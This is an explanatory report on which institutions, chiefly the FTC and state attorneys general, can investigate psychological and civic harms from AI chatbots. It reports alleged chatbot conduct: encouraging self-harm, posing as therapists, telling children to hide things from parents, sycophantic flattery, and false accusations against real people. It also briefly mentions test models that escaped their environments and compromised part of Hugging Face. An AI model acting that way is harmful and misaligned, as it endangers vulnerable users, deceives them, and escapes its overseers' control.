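# Which institutions can investigate psychological and civic harms caused by AI systems

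## What these harms are and what an investigation has to do

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems can cause harm that isn't physical, such as deepening a user's distress, damaging a reputation or misleading voters. Consumer protection agencies, state attorneys general, privacy regulators, election authorities and courts have some power to investigate such harms, and most of them got that power long before chatbots existed.

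Three cases illustrate the range of these harms. A 2024 wrongful death lawsuit concerns Character.AI, a service where users talk with chatbots that play characters. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the suit alleges that the chatbots drew a child into an exploitative relationship, fed his suicidal thoughts and contributed to his death. A different chatbot accused a journalist of serious crimes because the model misread the journalist's career covering trials for abuse and fraud. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) includes the episode among 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024. Shortly before New Hampshire's January 2024 presidential primary, voters in the state received phone calls in which an AI imitation of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in it.

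A companion chatbot is one that people use as a friend, partner or confidant, or that a company designs for that purpose. Civic harm is harm to people as citizens, such as deception about voting.

### Tangible and intangible harm

Several later projects have borrowed their vocabulary for sorting such cases from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) defines tangible harm as material harm that a third party can observe, verify afterwards and be certain occurred, such as a broken arm or lost income. Intangible harm either cannot be directly observed or has no material or physical effect. Examples include psychological injury, a damaged reputation, lost trust and a violated right. The event that causes intangible harm and its consequences may still be visible. In the paper's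 example, a child comes across a violent video. An onlooker can see the video and the child's tears, but the child could be harmed without crying or without anyone there to see it.

An AI harm in this framework has four elements: (1) an entity (a person, group, company or place) that experienced (2) a harm event or harm issue (3) directly linked to the behavior of (4) an AI system. A harm event is harm that definitely occurred, while a harm issue is harm that did not occur but reasonably could have. Harm from misuse counts even when the software works exactly as designed, as when a person makes deepfake pornography or uses a cloned voice on the phone.

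Each harm is either tangible or intangible, but an intangible harm can lead to a tangible one, and psychological injury is sometimes recorded only when it does. In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, Jiao, Chen and colleagues (2026) coded 1,331 publicly reported AI incidents involving children. They coded a Character.AI case by its outcome, a boy's death, and so entered it under loss of life. If he had survived, there might have been no incident to code. The months of conversation before his death appear in their data only as a design failure, under "overreliance or misleading anthropomorphic design".

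Records of intangible harm are less consistent than records of injuries and losses, partly because people disagree about what counts as a harm. CSET's annotators agreed most readily about deaths and disagreed more often about whether an intangible harm had happened. In one of their test cases, a Scottish soccer club's automated camera kept following a referee's bald head instead of the ball. Some people would call this a disappointment for the fans, while others would say the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, which is a harm.

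The agreement figures from Jiao and colleagues support the same conclusion, but only loosely, because they cover physical harms too. Two coders separately classified a sample of 150 incidents. Their agreement on the category of harm was 0.73, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The conventional threshold for firm conclusions is 0.80.

The choice of categories also affects which harms get recorded. When CSET applied its framework to the AI Incident Database, a public collection built mostly from news reports, it recorded three kinds of intangible harm: detrimental content such as misinformation and hate speech, unequal treatment of protected groups, and harm to rights or democratic norms. Hoffmann and Frase chose these partly because annotators could judge them with enough certainty, and left psychological harm for possible future editions. They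 also stopped separating events from issues for intangible harms, because the distinction was too unclear and the news reports had too little detail. CSET's project, which ran from June 2022 to June 2024, therefore had a category for misled voters but none for distressed chatbot users. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker*, which builds on CSET's list, has since added psychological harm and epistemic harm (damage to what people know or believe). Because it rates incidents one at a time, it misses harm that builds up across many events.

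Incident databases also depend on which harms get reported. When Hoffmann and Frase checked the AI Incident Database in 2023, more than 99 percent of its reports were in English, and newsworthy harms were probably over-represented. Jiao and colleagues found 409 incidents of psychological harm to individual children. The only larger category was dignity and identity, with 475 incidents, most of them involving sexualized images or sexual exploitation. They recorded one case of individual reputational harm and none of desensitization, though their codebook included it. They warn that these counts do not measure how common each harm is, because public reporting favors sudden, legally actionable events over harm that accumulates in private.

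Even incidents that get into a database can be misclassified. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* examined a random sample of 20 reports that its source database had not labeled as privacy or ethics issues, and found that 12 of them fitted the definitions of those issues.

### Five tasks for an investigator

An institution that investigates one of these harms has to learn of it, have jurisdiction, compel evidence, establish the cause and obtain a remedy. Most institutions are good at some of these tasks and poor at others.

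Investigators may struggle to learn of these harms because the company best placed to notice them has little reason to report them. *A Collaborative, Human-Centred Taxonomy of AI, Algorithmic, and Automation Harms* (2024) attributes this to the risk of lawsuits and bad press for developers that admit problems when no law requires them to report. Investigators therefore depend on families, journalists and complaints, which works badly when victims do not know they have been harmed. A false accusation may appear only on a stranger's screen, and someone who has grown dependent on a companion chatbot may not think of it as an injury. A formal reporting system might fill some of the gap. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, include events that affect rights as well as safety in what such a system would collect, which would at least bring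 intangible harms within its scope.

Jurisdiction is legal authority over a particular party and a particular kind of conduct. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, says it can investigate businesses in or affecting commerce, with exceptions that include banks and common carriers (FTC, 2025). A data protection authority can act only when personal data is at stake. A court usually needs a plaintiff who has suffered an injury, which makes civic harms hard to bring to court. CSET's annotators could record an intangible harm to any group they could characterize, such as people of a certain age or race, without identifying a single member. A lawsuit generally cannot list "voters" as the injured party, although a database can. The wrongdoer is also not always an AI company. In one incident from 2023–2024, a political figure reportedly used AI to fake a celebrity's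 endorsement of his presidential campaign, and authority over the company that made the tool would not extend to him.

The company holds most of the evidence, including the chat log (the stored record of a user's conversation with a chatbot) and its own tests and internal messages. To get these against the company's will, an investigator needs compulsory process, a legal demand that the recipient must obey. The investigator may need the whole log rather than a screenshot of the worst message because, as Jiao and colleagues point out, a conversation can create emotional dependency over weeks although no single reply breaks any policy. Voluntary requests have had mixed results. *Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* counts four incidents in which developers refused to deal with a system's false output and withheld details of its design, testing or operation from government agencies.

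In law, general causation asks whether a thing can produce a kind of harm at all, and specific causation asks whether it produced this person's harm. CSET's "direct link" is a version of specific causation. The AI need not be the only cause, but the harm must not be one that would have happened anyway if the system had been absent or had behaved differently. Hoffmann and Frase give two examples. A driverless metro train in Delhi hit a wall because staff had not set the brakes, which fails the test. A self-driving Uber in Arizona killed a pedestrian after its software struggled to classify jaywalkers as pedestrians, which passes. The test is much harder to apply to psychological and civic harms. A despairing teenager may have had other reasons for despair, and a voter who stayed home might have done so anyway. Incident databases cannot settle whether the AI caused the harm in such cases, and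 Jiao and colleagues claim only association for the patterns in theirs.

How much of this an institution has to prove depends on the institution. Under the FTC's standard, a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material, and unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits do not outweigh. Because likelihood is enough, the agency can act on a misleading safety claim without showing that the claim hurt any particular child, while a family that sues over a death has to show that the product contributed to it.

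A remedy may be money, a correction, the deletion of data or an order to change the product. In five of the 202 incidents, developers tried to remove false information or correct a model's behavior, but the problem came back. Voluntary changes may not last either. Character Technologies, which makes Character.AI, restricted minors' access to some features and then went into bankruptcy. In October 2026 a coalition of 40 attorneys general raised the concern that a buyer could reverse those restrictions, which no order required. The buyer might also acquire users' private conversations, including children's.

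### Study, investigation, enforcement action and lawsuit

People often use "investigation" for four kinds of proceeding, which differ in whether anyone is accused and in what outcomes are possible.

In a study, an agency examines how an industry works without accusing anyone of wrongdoing. In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta, Snap and Character Technologies, to explain how they test and monitor the effects of their chatbots on children and teenagers. It issued these demands, known as 6(b) orders, under Section 6(b) of the FTC Act. Companies must answer, and one that fails to do so owes a daily penalty after a 30-day grace period. The agency usually publishes a report at the end, but a study cannot by itself make a company change its chatbot or pay a victim.

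An investigation, in the strict sense, examines whether particular companies have broken the law. The FTC investigates suspected unfair or deceptive practices by issuing civil investigative demands, which can require documents, testimony and written answers. If a company refuses, the agency can ask a federal court to order compliance, and defying that order is contempt. The public generally hears nothing at this stage, but there are exceptions. CBS News' *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks* reports that on September 30, 2026, the agency confirmed an inquiry, opened that summer, into the risks that AI companies' technology may pose to consumers. An investigation can end in a settlement, formal charges or no action, and if no action follows, outsiders may never learn what the investigators found.

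In an enforcement action, the government accuses someone of breaking the law and seeks a binding result. The FTC can do this once it has "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law. It can bring the case before an administrative law judge inside the agency or, if it wants an injunction, go directly to a federal court. A company that settles signs a consent order without admitting liability. If a company contests the case within the agency and loses, the agency orders it to stop, and the company can appeal. Civil penalties often come only later, if the company violates that order, and compensation for consumers requires another court case.

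State enforcement often looks like an ordinary lawsuit, but it is enforcement because the plaintiff is a state suing on behalf of its public. AsiaOne's *States sue AI giant OpenAI, saying its popular chatbot is hurting children* (2026) describes claims by at least eight states under their consumer protection laws. Platformer's *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) adds that the attorneys general filed in eight separate state courts.

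In a private lawsuit, the plaintiff is the injured person or their family. James Keene, a former FBI operative by his own account, is suing Google over AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries in its search results. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports his allegation, so far unproven, that Google stated he was serving a life sentence for murdering three women. If a US case survives the first attempts to dismiss it, the plaintiff gets discovery, in which each side must hand over relevant evidence. The case may then end in a judgment, with damages if the plaintiff wins, but most civil cases settle first. *AI Companions Face FTC Complaint and New EU Rules* (Mills, 2026) counts settlements in five wrongful death cases against companion platforms. A settlement can compensate a family, but it usually leaves no public finding about what the chatbot did.

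One kind of proceeding can lead to another. Several states began investigating Character.AI because of the 2024 lawsuit, and they identified potential violations of consumer protection and privacy law.

### Who should do the investigating

Supporters of consumer agencies value their power to demand records before anyone has proved an injury, and advocates have filed a 67-page complaint about companion chatbots with the FTC. State attorneys general assert their own role by suing. Iowa's Brenna Bird, for example, sued OpenAI, accusing it of lying to the people of her state. Privacy campaigners look to data protection authorities, and Mills notes that Italy's authority fined the companion app Replika €5 million. Legislators in California, New York and Connecticut have preferred specialized rules for companion chatbots. California's law also lets individuals sue, which suits lawyers who trust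 courts and discovery more than regulators. Researchers at CSET have proposed an independent investigation agency that would find facts instead of assigning blame. Ambrose (2026), writing for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, comes closer to rejecting all of these options in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children*. Ambrose warns of moral panic and a patchwork of state laws, and would rely on transparency, parental controls, industry standards and safeguards aimed at documented harms.

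## Consumer protection agencies and the US Federal Trade Commission

The case for consumer agencies is that the laws they already enforce are broad. Section 5 of the FTC Act forbids unfair or deceptive practices in commerce, whatever the product. According to the FTC's 1980 policy statement on unfairness, Congress chose general wording because legislators thought any list of forbidden practices would soon go out of date or leave loopholes. If a company advertises a chatbot as safe for teenagers and it isn't, the prohibition applies just as it would to a furnace or a diet pill. The FTC can act without a new AI law and without waiting for someone to die.

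A consumer agency can also examine a product as a whole. A family's lawsuit usually starts from one person's chat log, while the FTC can ask what a company promised all its users, what it found in testing and which safeguards it rejected. Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, told the regulatory news service MLex (2026) in June 2026 that he would apply the agency's established powers to chatbots instead of creating new legal doctrines for AI.

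### The deception test

The FTC (1983) set out its test for deception in a letter to Congress. The test covers omissions and practices as well as false statements. A point is material if it is likely to affect which product people choose or how they use it.

The FTC doesn't need to find an injured person because it treats injury and materiality as "different names for the same concept." It considers injury likely if the truth would have changed consumers' choices. It also presumes that express claims and significant safety claims are material.

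When a company aims a product at children, the elderly or the terminally ill, the "reasonable consumer" in this test is a reasonable member of that group. That could decide a case about a companion chatbot, where the damaging belief may be that the character has real feelings. The FTC does not hold sellers responsible for every foolish misunderstanding, and its 1983 letter gives the example of people who think all Danish pastry comes from Denmark. A company could argue that an adult who believes a chatbot loves them has made the same sort of mistake, but that argument is much weaker if the company marketed the character to lonely people or to 14-year-olds. A disclaimer may not protect the company either, because in the FTC's view fine print does not necessarily correct a misleading overall impression.

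Deception law is less useful when a company has promised little. A slogan such as "always here for you" might count as puffery, which is exaggeration that ordinary consumers don't take seriously. The FTC can treat silence about a known danger as a misleading omission, but it may need evidence of what consumers expected.

### Unfairness and emotional harm

Unfairness depends on injury and requires no false claim, so it seems to suit cases in which a chatbot whose maker promised nothing still deepened a user's despair. Such cases are difficult, however, because the FTC wrote in its 1980 statement that "emotional impact and other more subjective types of harm" will "not ordinarily make a practice unfair".

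The FTC was thinking of advertisements that offend some viewers' tastes or beliefs, a very different harm from a teenager becoming suicidal, but its wording covers emotional impact in general. The agency had reasons for caution when it set the 1980 limits. According to an FTC speech on the history of its unfairness power, the Commission had misused that power in the 1970s to legislate against perceived violations of public policy, which alarmed Congress. In 1994 Congress wrote the three-part injury test into the FTC Act but left out the sentence about emotional impact, so a later Commission could probably revise that sentence without new legislation.

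The limit is a fairly small obstacle in cases involving self-harm. In the same passage, the FTC accepted that unwarranted health and safety risks can make a practice unfair. It cited a 1973 settlement with Philip Morris, which had distributed free sample razor blades in a way that could have let small children get hold of them. The same reasoning applies to a chatbot that tends to encourage suicidal users to harm themselves, because the threatened injury is physical and a significant risk of concrete harm can be enough for the agency to act. The FTC would still need evidence that the chatbot is likely to give such replies, and one terrible conversation might not be sufficient.

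A footnote allows a narrower exception for emotional harm itself. In an "extreme case" where someone could clearly demonstrate tangible injury, emotional effects "might possibly be considered". The FTC compared this to the law that bans debt collectors from making harassing late-night calls. The exception may not add much in practice, since an agency that can demonstrate tangible injury has less need to rely on emotional harm.

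Compulsive use is harder to challenge as an unfair practice. The most helpful part of the FTC's policy statement on unfairness concerns sellers who create or exploit an obstacle to free choice. Its examples include a dance studio whose salesmen would not let a customer leave the room until the customer signed a contract, and sellers who promoted fraudulent cures to seriously ill cancer patients. A chatbot that pleads with a lonely user not to log off is similar in some ways, but the comparison mostly helps show that the user could not reasonably avoid the injury. The FTC must also show that the injury is substantial, and in both examples the sellers were after the customer's money.

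Subscriptions and in-app purchases might count as financial injury, and evidence of lost sleep might show a health risk. The FTC can also treat a small harm to many people as substantial. The company would reply that users enjoy the product and that some find comfort in it. The agency would have to weigh those benefits, along with any harm a remedy would do to innovation. Heavy use without financial injury, health damage or manipulation probably would not meet the test.

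The nearest precedent is the FTC's 2022 case against Epic Games, the maker of the video game Fortnite. The FTC alleged that Epic acted unfairly by turning on voice and text chat by default, which exposed children and teenagers to bullying, harassment and psychologically traumatizing material. Epic settled, so no court ruled on that claim. A chatbot case would also differ because the company's own software, rather than other users, would produce the harmful words.

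New state laws could strengthen an unfairness case. Under the 1980 statement, the FTC can use established public policy as evidence that a practice injures people, provided that the policy is widely shared and not the decision of a single state. MLex counted at least seven states with specific restrictions on how chatbots interact with minors. The 1994 amendment still allows the FTC to use public policy as evidence, but not as the main basis for finding a practice unfair.

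Neither Section 5 test offers much protection to people who are not customers. The New Hampshire voters who heard the imitation of President Biden were not choosing a product, and a nonprofit campaign would generally fall outside the FTC's authority. The journalist whom a chatbot accused of serious crimes may never have used that chatbot. The FTC could act against a company that exaggerated its model's accuracy about elections or people, but that case would concern what the company told its customers and might not help the voters or the journalist.

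### How the FTC compels answers

Before the FTC issues compulsory demands, its commissioners adopt a resolution. They adopted the one for chatbots, *Resolution Directing Use of Compulsory Process to Collect Information from Companies* (2025), on September 10. They cited media reports that some companies had released AI companions without adequately evaluating or monitoring the risks to children. They also authorized "any and all compulsory process", which would let staff make demands beyond the 6(b) orders the commissioners sent that day.

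After the FTC serves a demand, the company discusses it with agency staff, who may agree to narrow it. A company that still objects can petition to limit or quash the demand. The full Commission decides that petition, so the agency is the first to rule on whether its own demand is excessive. Courts become involved only if the company still refuses to comply. For a 6(b) order, the Commission sends a notice of default before going to court.

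The FTC can use a civil investigative demand (CID) to seek physical objects, documents and testimony, and can serve one on a company outside the territorial reach of US courts. News reports often call these demands subpoenas, but the FTC's consumer protection bureau can use only CIDs to investigate unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC can share confidential material with other enforcement agencies that promise to keep it confidential, so the evidence it collects could support another agency's case.

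### The 2025 chatbot study

After a 3–0 vote, the FTC sent its orders to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI. Each company had 45 days from service, until late October 2025, to file a report, and a company official had to swear to its contents. In a cover letter, Tabor (2025), the Commission's secretary, asked each company for a call by September 25 to discuss timing and format. Within 14 days of service, each company also had to identify any question it could not fully answer and name whoever held the missing information.

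The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) defines an AI companion broadly enough to include a general-purpose assistant that can offer emotional support, advice or entertainment. It divides users into children under 13, teenagers from 13 to 17, young adults from 18 to 24, and adults 25 or older. It also has a category for all minors and allows for any narrower age ranges under 25 that a company already uses.

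For each age group, the companies had to report monthly users, subscribers and revenue. They also had to report how long people spent chatting per session, per day and per month, at the median and at the 75th and 95th percentiles. The 95th percentile is important because dependence would show up among the heaviest users, whose chat times the median doesn't reflect. The companies also had to provide annual lists of the 100 most popular characters for each age group, ranked by number of users, by chat frequency and by chat length.

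The FTC asked about decisions as well as usage:

- how the company makes money from engagement, and any plans to make chats longer or more frequent
- which safeguards it considered before and after release, and why it rejected any of them
- who approved each version for release
- how often the chatbot produced sexually themed replies, by age group, and how the company decided what to allow for minors
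- complaints from users, with identifying details removed, and documents about concerns that employees raised
- any research connecting the product with harm, including outside research that the company had obtained

The order's definition of "negative impact" covers any actual or potential adverse effect related "in whole or in part" to a chatbot's replies, design or use, "including extended or excessive use". The study can therefore examine compulsive use that the FTC might struggle to challenge as unfair. Companies had to report the date, the affected user's age group and the action they took for every reply they had themselves linked to a negative impact.

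The commissioners' resolution named the elderly as a vulnerable group, but the figures they ordered put everyone over 25 in one age band, so they cannot separate older adults from younger ones. Scott and Gillibrand (2026), the leaders of the Senate's Special Committee on Aging, wrote to Ferguson in February 2026 about the risks of chatbots to older adults and people with disabilities. The FTC mostly requested samples, statistics and internal documents, and it told companies not to disclose customers' communications beyond what it had specifically requested. Such data can reveal a pattern across millions of users but may explain little about the last months of one person's life.

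The report had not appeared by early December 2026. Ferguson told MLex in June that he expected to release it "sometime next year", in 2027. He said that companies were cooperating and that data was arriving, about eight months after the original deadline. He also said that a 6(b) study usually takes around five years, and that the agency chose a small group of companies so that the findings would not be outdated when they were published. Chatbots can change considerably even in two years. The public version may also be less specific than the evidence the agency collected, because the FTC has promised to report confidential business information only in aggregate or anonymously. Parents might therefore learn how companies in general test for harm to teenagers, but not which company tested least.

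### The 2026 investigation of AI companies

The wider inquiry that the FTC confirmed on September 30, 2026 could lead to enforcement. It followed reports that AI agents had escaped test environments and attacked other systems. In the most prominent case, OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had compromised part of the AI platform Hugging Face. The inquiry was already under way by then, according to *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs* (Walker, 2026).

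On October 14 the FTC sent civil investigative demands to OpenAI and Anthropic. An FTC spokesperson confirmed the demands in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) and said they concerned potential consumer protection violations. An unnamed source told Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, that each demand runs to more than 50 pages and covers security incidents, safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies. The source also said the FTC plans to send demands to outside AI organizations and make top executives testify.

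The public accounts focus on security incidents, and none establishes that the FTC is examining users' mental health. The request for marketing materials is still relevant because investigators could compare what a company told the public about safety with what its staff knew. A deception case about teenagers would depend mainly on the same comparison. It is unclear whether the agency will make that comparison for chatbots' psychological effects.

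Ferguson's position complicates the inquiry. He co-chairs President Trump's Super Intelligence Force, a new federal body that has announced a requirement for AI companies to report and fix incidents immediately. Walker recounts that Ferguson has also accused AI companies of trying to frighten Americans into supporting a regulatory "moat" against smaller competitors. His influence in the White House may get the FTC faster answers from companies, but it also makes the investigation likely to follow the priorities of the administration, which until recently had taken a mostly hands-off approach to AI.

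### The record so far

The FTC's AI cases have mostly concerned exaggerated claims about products. The agency finalized an order against DoNotPay, which had advertised the "world's first robot lawyer". Workado settled over allegedly false claims that its software could tell AI-written text from human writing. Neither case involved a chatbot that hurt someone while working as designed.

The agency has also retreated from a broader theory that a company can be responsible for supplying a tool that others use to deceive. In 2024 it finalized a consent order on that basis against Rytr, an AI writing tool that people could use to generate fake reviews. Ferguson dissented. In December 2025, with Ferguson as chairman, the FTC set the order aside, saying its complaint had unduly burdened AI innovation. The reversal showed that a change of leadership can undo a finished case. It also weakens the FTC's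 already limited role in civic harm, because an investigator would need a similar theory to pursue the maker of a voice-cloning tool after a fake call to voters.

Advocacy groups have asked the FTC to act on emotional harm. In January 2025 the Young People's Alliance, Encode and the Tech Justice Law Project filed a complaint about Replika, a companion app whose users create a virtual friend or partner. They alleged that its maker marketed it deceptively to vulnerable people and designed it to encourage emotional dependence. The marketing allegation easily fits the 1983 test, but the 1980 statement is an obstacle to the allegation about dependence. Anyone can file such a complaint, but the FTC has no duty to open a case.

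No published FTC complaint appears to have alleged that a chatbot caused psychological harm. The agency came closest in January 2025, when it referred a complaint about Snap's My AI chatbot to the Justice Department over alleged risks to young users. In his June 2026 interview with MLex, Ferguson expressed respect for Florida's attorney general, who had just sued OpenAI, but said he wanted the FTC to understand the market before filing its own cases.

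There is a good argument for that order of events, since a badly prepared case could set a precedent that protects the whole industry. But waiting also delays a decision about a companion chatbot that could influence many companies. If the FTC won a contested case before its own administrative judges, it could seek civil penalties from other companies that knew of the ruling and continued the same practice. Settlements don't have that effect. The agency has not begun a contested case about a companion chatbot.

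In June 2025 Italy's competition and consumer authority, the AGCM, opened an investigation into whether DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, warned users clearly enough that its chatbot could produce false information. About half a year later it closed the case in return for binding commitments to make the warnings clearer. The AGCM did not have to prove that a false answer had injured anyone, and it got a foreign developer to make a change in less time than the FTC has spent on its study. It can also fine a company for a first unfair practice, which the FTC generally cannot do under Section 5. The remedy was modest, though. A clearer warning may make users more skeptical, but it doesn't correct a false statement about someone else, and a person who already depends on a chatbot may ignore it.

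## US state attorneys general

An attorney general is a US state's chief legal officer and can enforce the state's consumer laws against out-of-state companies that do business with its residents. Supporters think attorneys general are the most active investigators of chatbot harms, and the record so far mostly supports this view. Kentucky has sued Character Technologies, Utah has sued Snap over its My AI chatbot, and at least eight states have sued OpenAI, while the FTC has not yet brought a contested case over a companion chatbot.

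### Powers under state law

Every state has a consumer protection law similar to Section 5 of the FTC Act, and some of these laws are tougher. Kentucky's law forbids unfair, false, misleading or deceptive practices. Its attorney general can sue after finding "reason to believe" that someone is breaking the law and that a case would serve the public interest. According to the Commonwealth of Kentucky's *Complaint* (2026) against Character Technologies, a court can impose a penalty of up to $2,000 for each willful violation, and up to $25,000 for each breach of a later injunction. Kentucky can therefore seek a penalty for a first violation, which the FTC usually cannot. A single $2,000 penalty is trivial to an AI company, but the total could be large if a court counted every misled user as a separate violation.

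An attorney general can also sue even if no injured person or family has come forward. Under the doctrine of *parens patriae* ("parent of the country"), a state can sue to protect its residents as a group.

Kentucky also appears to define unfairness more broadly than the FTC does. The state calls the company's practices unfair because they offend public policy and are "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous". If Kentucky's courts accept that test, the state might win a claim about emotional manipulation that the FTC would struggle to bring, because the FTC must show substantial injury. Kentucky alleges substantial injury as well, so its claim does not depend entirely on the broader test.

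Many attorneys general supervise charities, which gives some of them influence outside consumer law. In 2025, California's Rob Bonta and Delaware's Kathleen Jennings used that role with OpenAI, then a Delaware nonprofit with headquarters in California. According to the law firm Kelley Drye's *Too Much Chatter?*, they met with the company and wrote to its board that its restructuring plan was subject to review. In the same letter, they raised news reports linking chatbot conversations to suicides. Bonta later said he felt "encouraged" after talking with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and that the company was working quickly on changes (Insurance Journal, 2025).

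States can also pool their staff, so a small office that could not spare lawyers to read chat records for a year can join a coalition and share the work with larger offices. Coalitions have handled much bigger cases. The American Bankruptcy Institute credits state leadership with helping to produce a $7.4 billion settlement, supported by 55 attorneys general or equivalent authorities, in the bankruptcy of the opioid maker Purdue Pharma.

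Consumer law is as hard to apply to civic harms at the state level as at the federal level. But many attorneys general can also enforce election or criminal law. New Hampshire's attorney general, for example, investigated the robocalls that imitated President Biden's voice.

### The investigations of Character.AI

Illinois and Massachusetts were among the states that began investigating Character.AI after the 2024 wrongful death suit, according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's *AG Campbell Seeks Consumer Protections In Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). On August 18, 2025, Texas announced an investigation of Character.AI and Meta AI Studio, Meta's tool for building chatbots. PPC Land's *US attorneys general target AI companies for child safety failures* describes two legal theories in the investigation: that the companies violated state privacy law, and that their mental health services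 deceived children.

The mental health theory avoids much of the difficulty of proving psychological harm. If a chatbot presents itself as a therapist, an investigator can show that its claim to be qualified is false without measuring anyone's distress. The states later made similar allegations together. The Minnesota Attorney General's *Attorney General Ellison asks court to protect children and consumers* (2026) lists characters that posed as licensed professionals, encouraged children to use illegal drugs and told them to hide content from their parents.

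Kentucky went to court on January 8, 2026. It sued Character Technologies and its founders, Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, on five grounds:

- unfair and deceptive practices, including false assurances about safety
- unfair collection and exploitation of children's data
- violation of the state's Consumer Data Protection Act, which took effect a week before the suit
- violation of other state privacy protections
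- unjust enrichment, for which the state wants the company to give up its profits

To support its deception claim, Kentucky compares what the company told the public with what it allegedly knew. In January 2023 Shazeer said the product would be very helpful to people who are "lonely or depressed". A year later the company said on its website that the product should never produce responses likely to harm users. Kentucky alleges that the company already had information about the risks that was not available to the public or the government.

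Kentucky told the court that some of its facts came from documents that Character Technologies had produced and marked confidential, and that its legal complaint quoted several of them. In the public version, the state redacted most of the conversations with chatbots, as well as details of two complaints that users sent in March and June 2025, months after the company had announced new protections for minors. Kentucky cites both user complaints as evidence that those protections did not work. The company's help center answered the March one with an automated message.

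Parts of the complaint were redacted because Kentucky had signed a confidentiality agreement with Character.AI and state law limits what the attorney general can disclose from an investigation. The state also argued that companies might hand over less in future if it published everything. It reserved the right to challenge the redactions, and the complaint became fully public in October 2026, according to BriefTea's *Kentucky Unredacts Character.AI Lawsuit*. In the filing, the state alleges that the chatbots sometimes advised users to injure, starve or kill themselves, as Horwitz (2026) describes in *Character.AI chatbots encouraged users to cut and starve themselves, Kentucky alleges*. Because of the redactions, parents waited nine months to learn what the attorney general had already read. Transcripts like those in the complaint are good evidence of what the chatbots wrote, but they cannot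 by themselves establish how common such replies were or what users did afterwards.

Kentucky also expected the company to invoke Section 230, a federal law that protects online services from liability for what other people post. The state argues that the law does not apply because the company's own model wrote the harmful messages. Kentucky brought only state-law claims, partly to keep the case in its own courts.

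### The OpenAI subpoena and other state demands

On June 12, 2026, a coalition of attorneys general served OpenAI with a subpoena. *OpenAI Investigated by State Attorneys General* (Goddard, 2026) quotes the Wall Street Journal's list of what the states want, which includes documents on advertising, user engagement and retention, consumer and health data, minors, seniors, and sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with or flatter users against their interests. OpenAI said it would "engage constructively", according to *OpenAI is facing investigation from a group of state attorneys general* (Moon, 2026).

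The states have not publicly explained their legal theory, but the combination of engagement and sycophancy suggests a possible one. If internal documents showed that OpenAI knew flattery kept people chatting and was bad for some of them, the states could use those documents in a deception or unfairness case. Asking about seniors also fills a gap in the FTC's study. It is unclear whether any of the state lawsuits against OpenAI relies on documents from this subpoena.

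Attorneys general can act much faster on plainly visible harms than on emotional dependence. In January 2026, California Attorney General Bonta opened an investigation into the use of Grok, xAI's chatbot, to make sexualized images of people without their consent. Within days he sent xAI a letter demanding that it stop (*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI*, 2026). Such a letter warns the company that a lawsuit may follow, but it is not a court order.

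### Who can sue under companion-chatbot laws

New York's companion-chatbot law leaves enforcement to the attorney general, so a New Yorker who notices a missing safeguard has to rely on that office. California's SB 243 lets people injured by a violation sue without waiting for an official to act.

California's attorney general can probably enforce SB 243, although the law creates no special enforcement role for the office. The state's general unfair competition law allows the attorney general to sue over unlawful business practices, and violating SB 243 would presumably count as one. Laws like SB 243 make investigations easier because the main question becomes whether the company has the safeguards the law requires. Federal efforts to override state AI laws could remove that advantage.

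### Objections to relying on the states

Most attorneys general are elected, and many later seek higher office. Suing an unpopular AI company over children's safety is good publicity. *Keeping Kids Safe* (Nguyen, 2026) reports that Oregon's attorney general, Dan Rayfield, announced a success in the Character.AI bankruptcy one day after launching an initiative of the same name. These political incentives don't make a case wrong, but they may affect which cases officials choose and whether their successors continue them.

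Bipartisan coalitions of attorneys general offer some protection against partisan cases, and they work best for harms that both parties recognize, such as a chatbot encouraging a child to self-harm. Republican and Democratic attorneys general are much less likely to agree about whether a chatbot's political answers mislead voters. An attorney general may therefore investigate those answers alone, and these are the cases where voters have most reason to suspect a political motive.

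Expertise is also uneven. Lawyers from Motley Rice, a private firm, signed Kentucky's complaint alongside the state's own lawyers. Outside firms let a small state take on a large company, but a firm whose fee depends on the money recovered has a reason to care more about penalties than about fixing the chatbot. Neither state nor private lawyers can replace engineers who understand how a company tests its models.

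The objection about fifty sets of rules is stronger when states regulate design than when they police deception. Two states could demand different age checks or warnings, and courts in the eight states suing OpenAI could issue conflicting orders. But every state forbids companies to lie about safety, and a company can make the same truthful statements in all fifty.

### The Character.AI bankruptcy

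Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy in Delaware on October 12, 2026, four days after Reuters reported on Kentucky's new filing. Chapter 11 allows a company to keep operating under court supervision while it reorganizes or sells its assets. The company's most sensitive assets were its users' conversations. *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026) reports that the company had 12 million monthly users worldwide, who spent an average of two hours a day on the platform.

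Two days later, 39 states and the District of Columbia filed a notice setting nine conditions for any buyer of the platform and its data. One condition was that the buyer honor users' opt-outs, as Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai faces 40 attorneys general over who can buy its users' chats*. The states also reserved the right to challenge a sale. Among its evidence, the notice cited tests by consumer groups in which a character posing as a therapist promised that whatever they shared would stay private.

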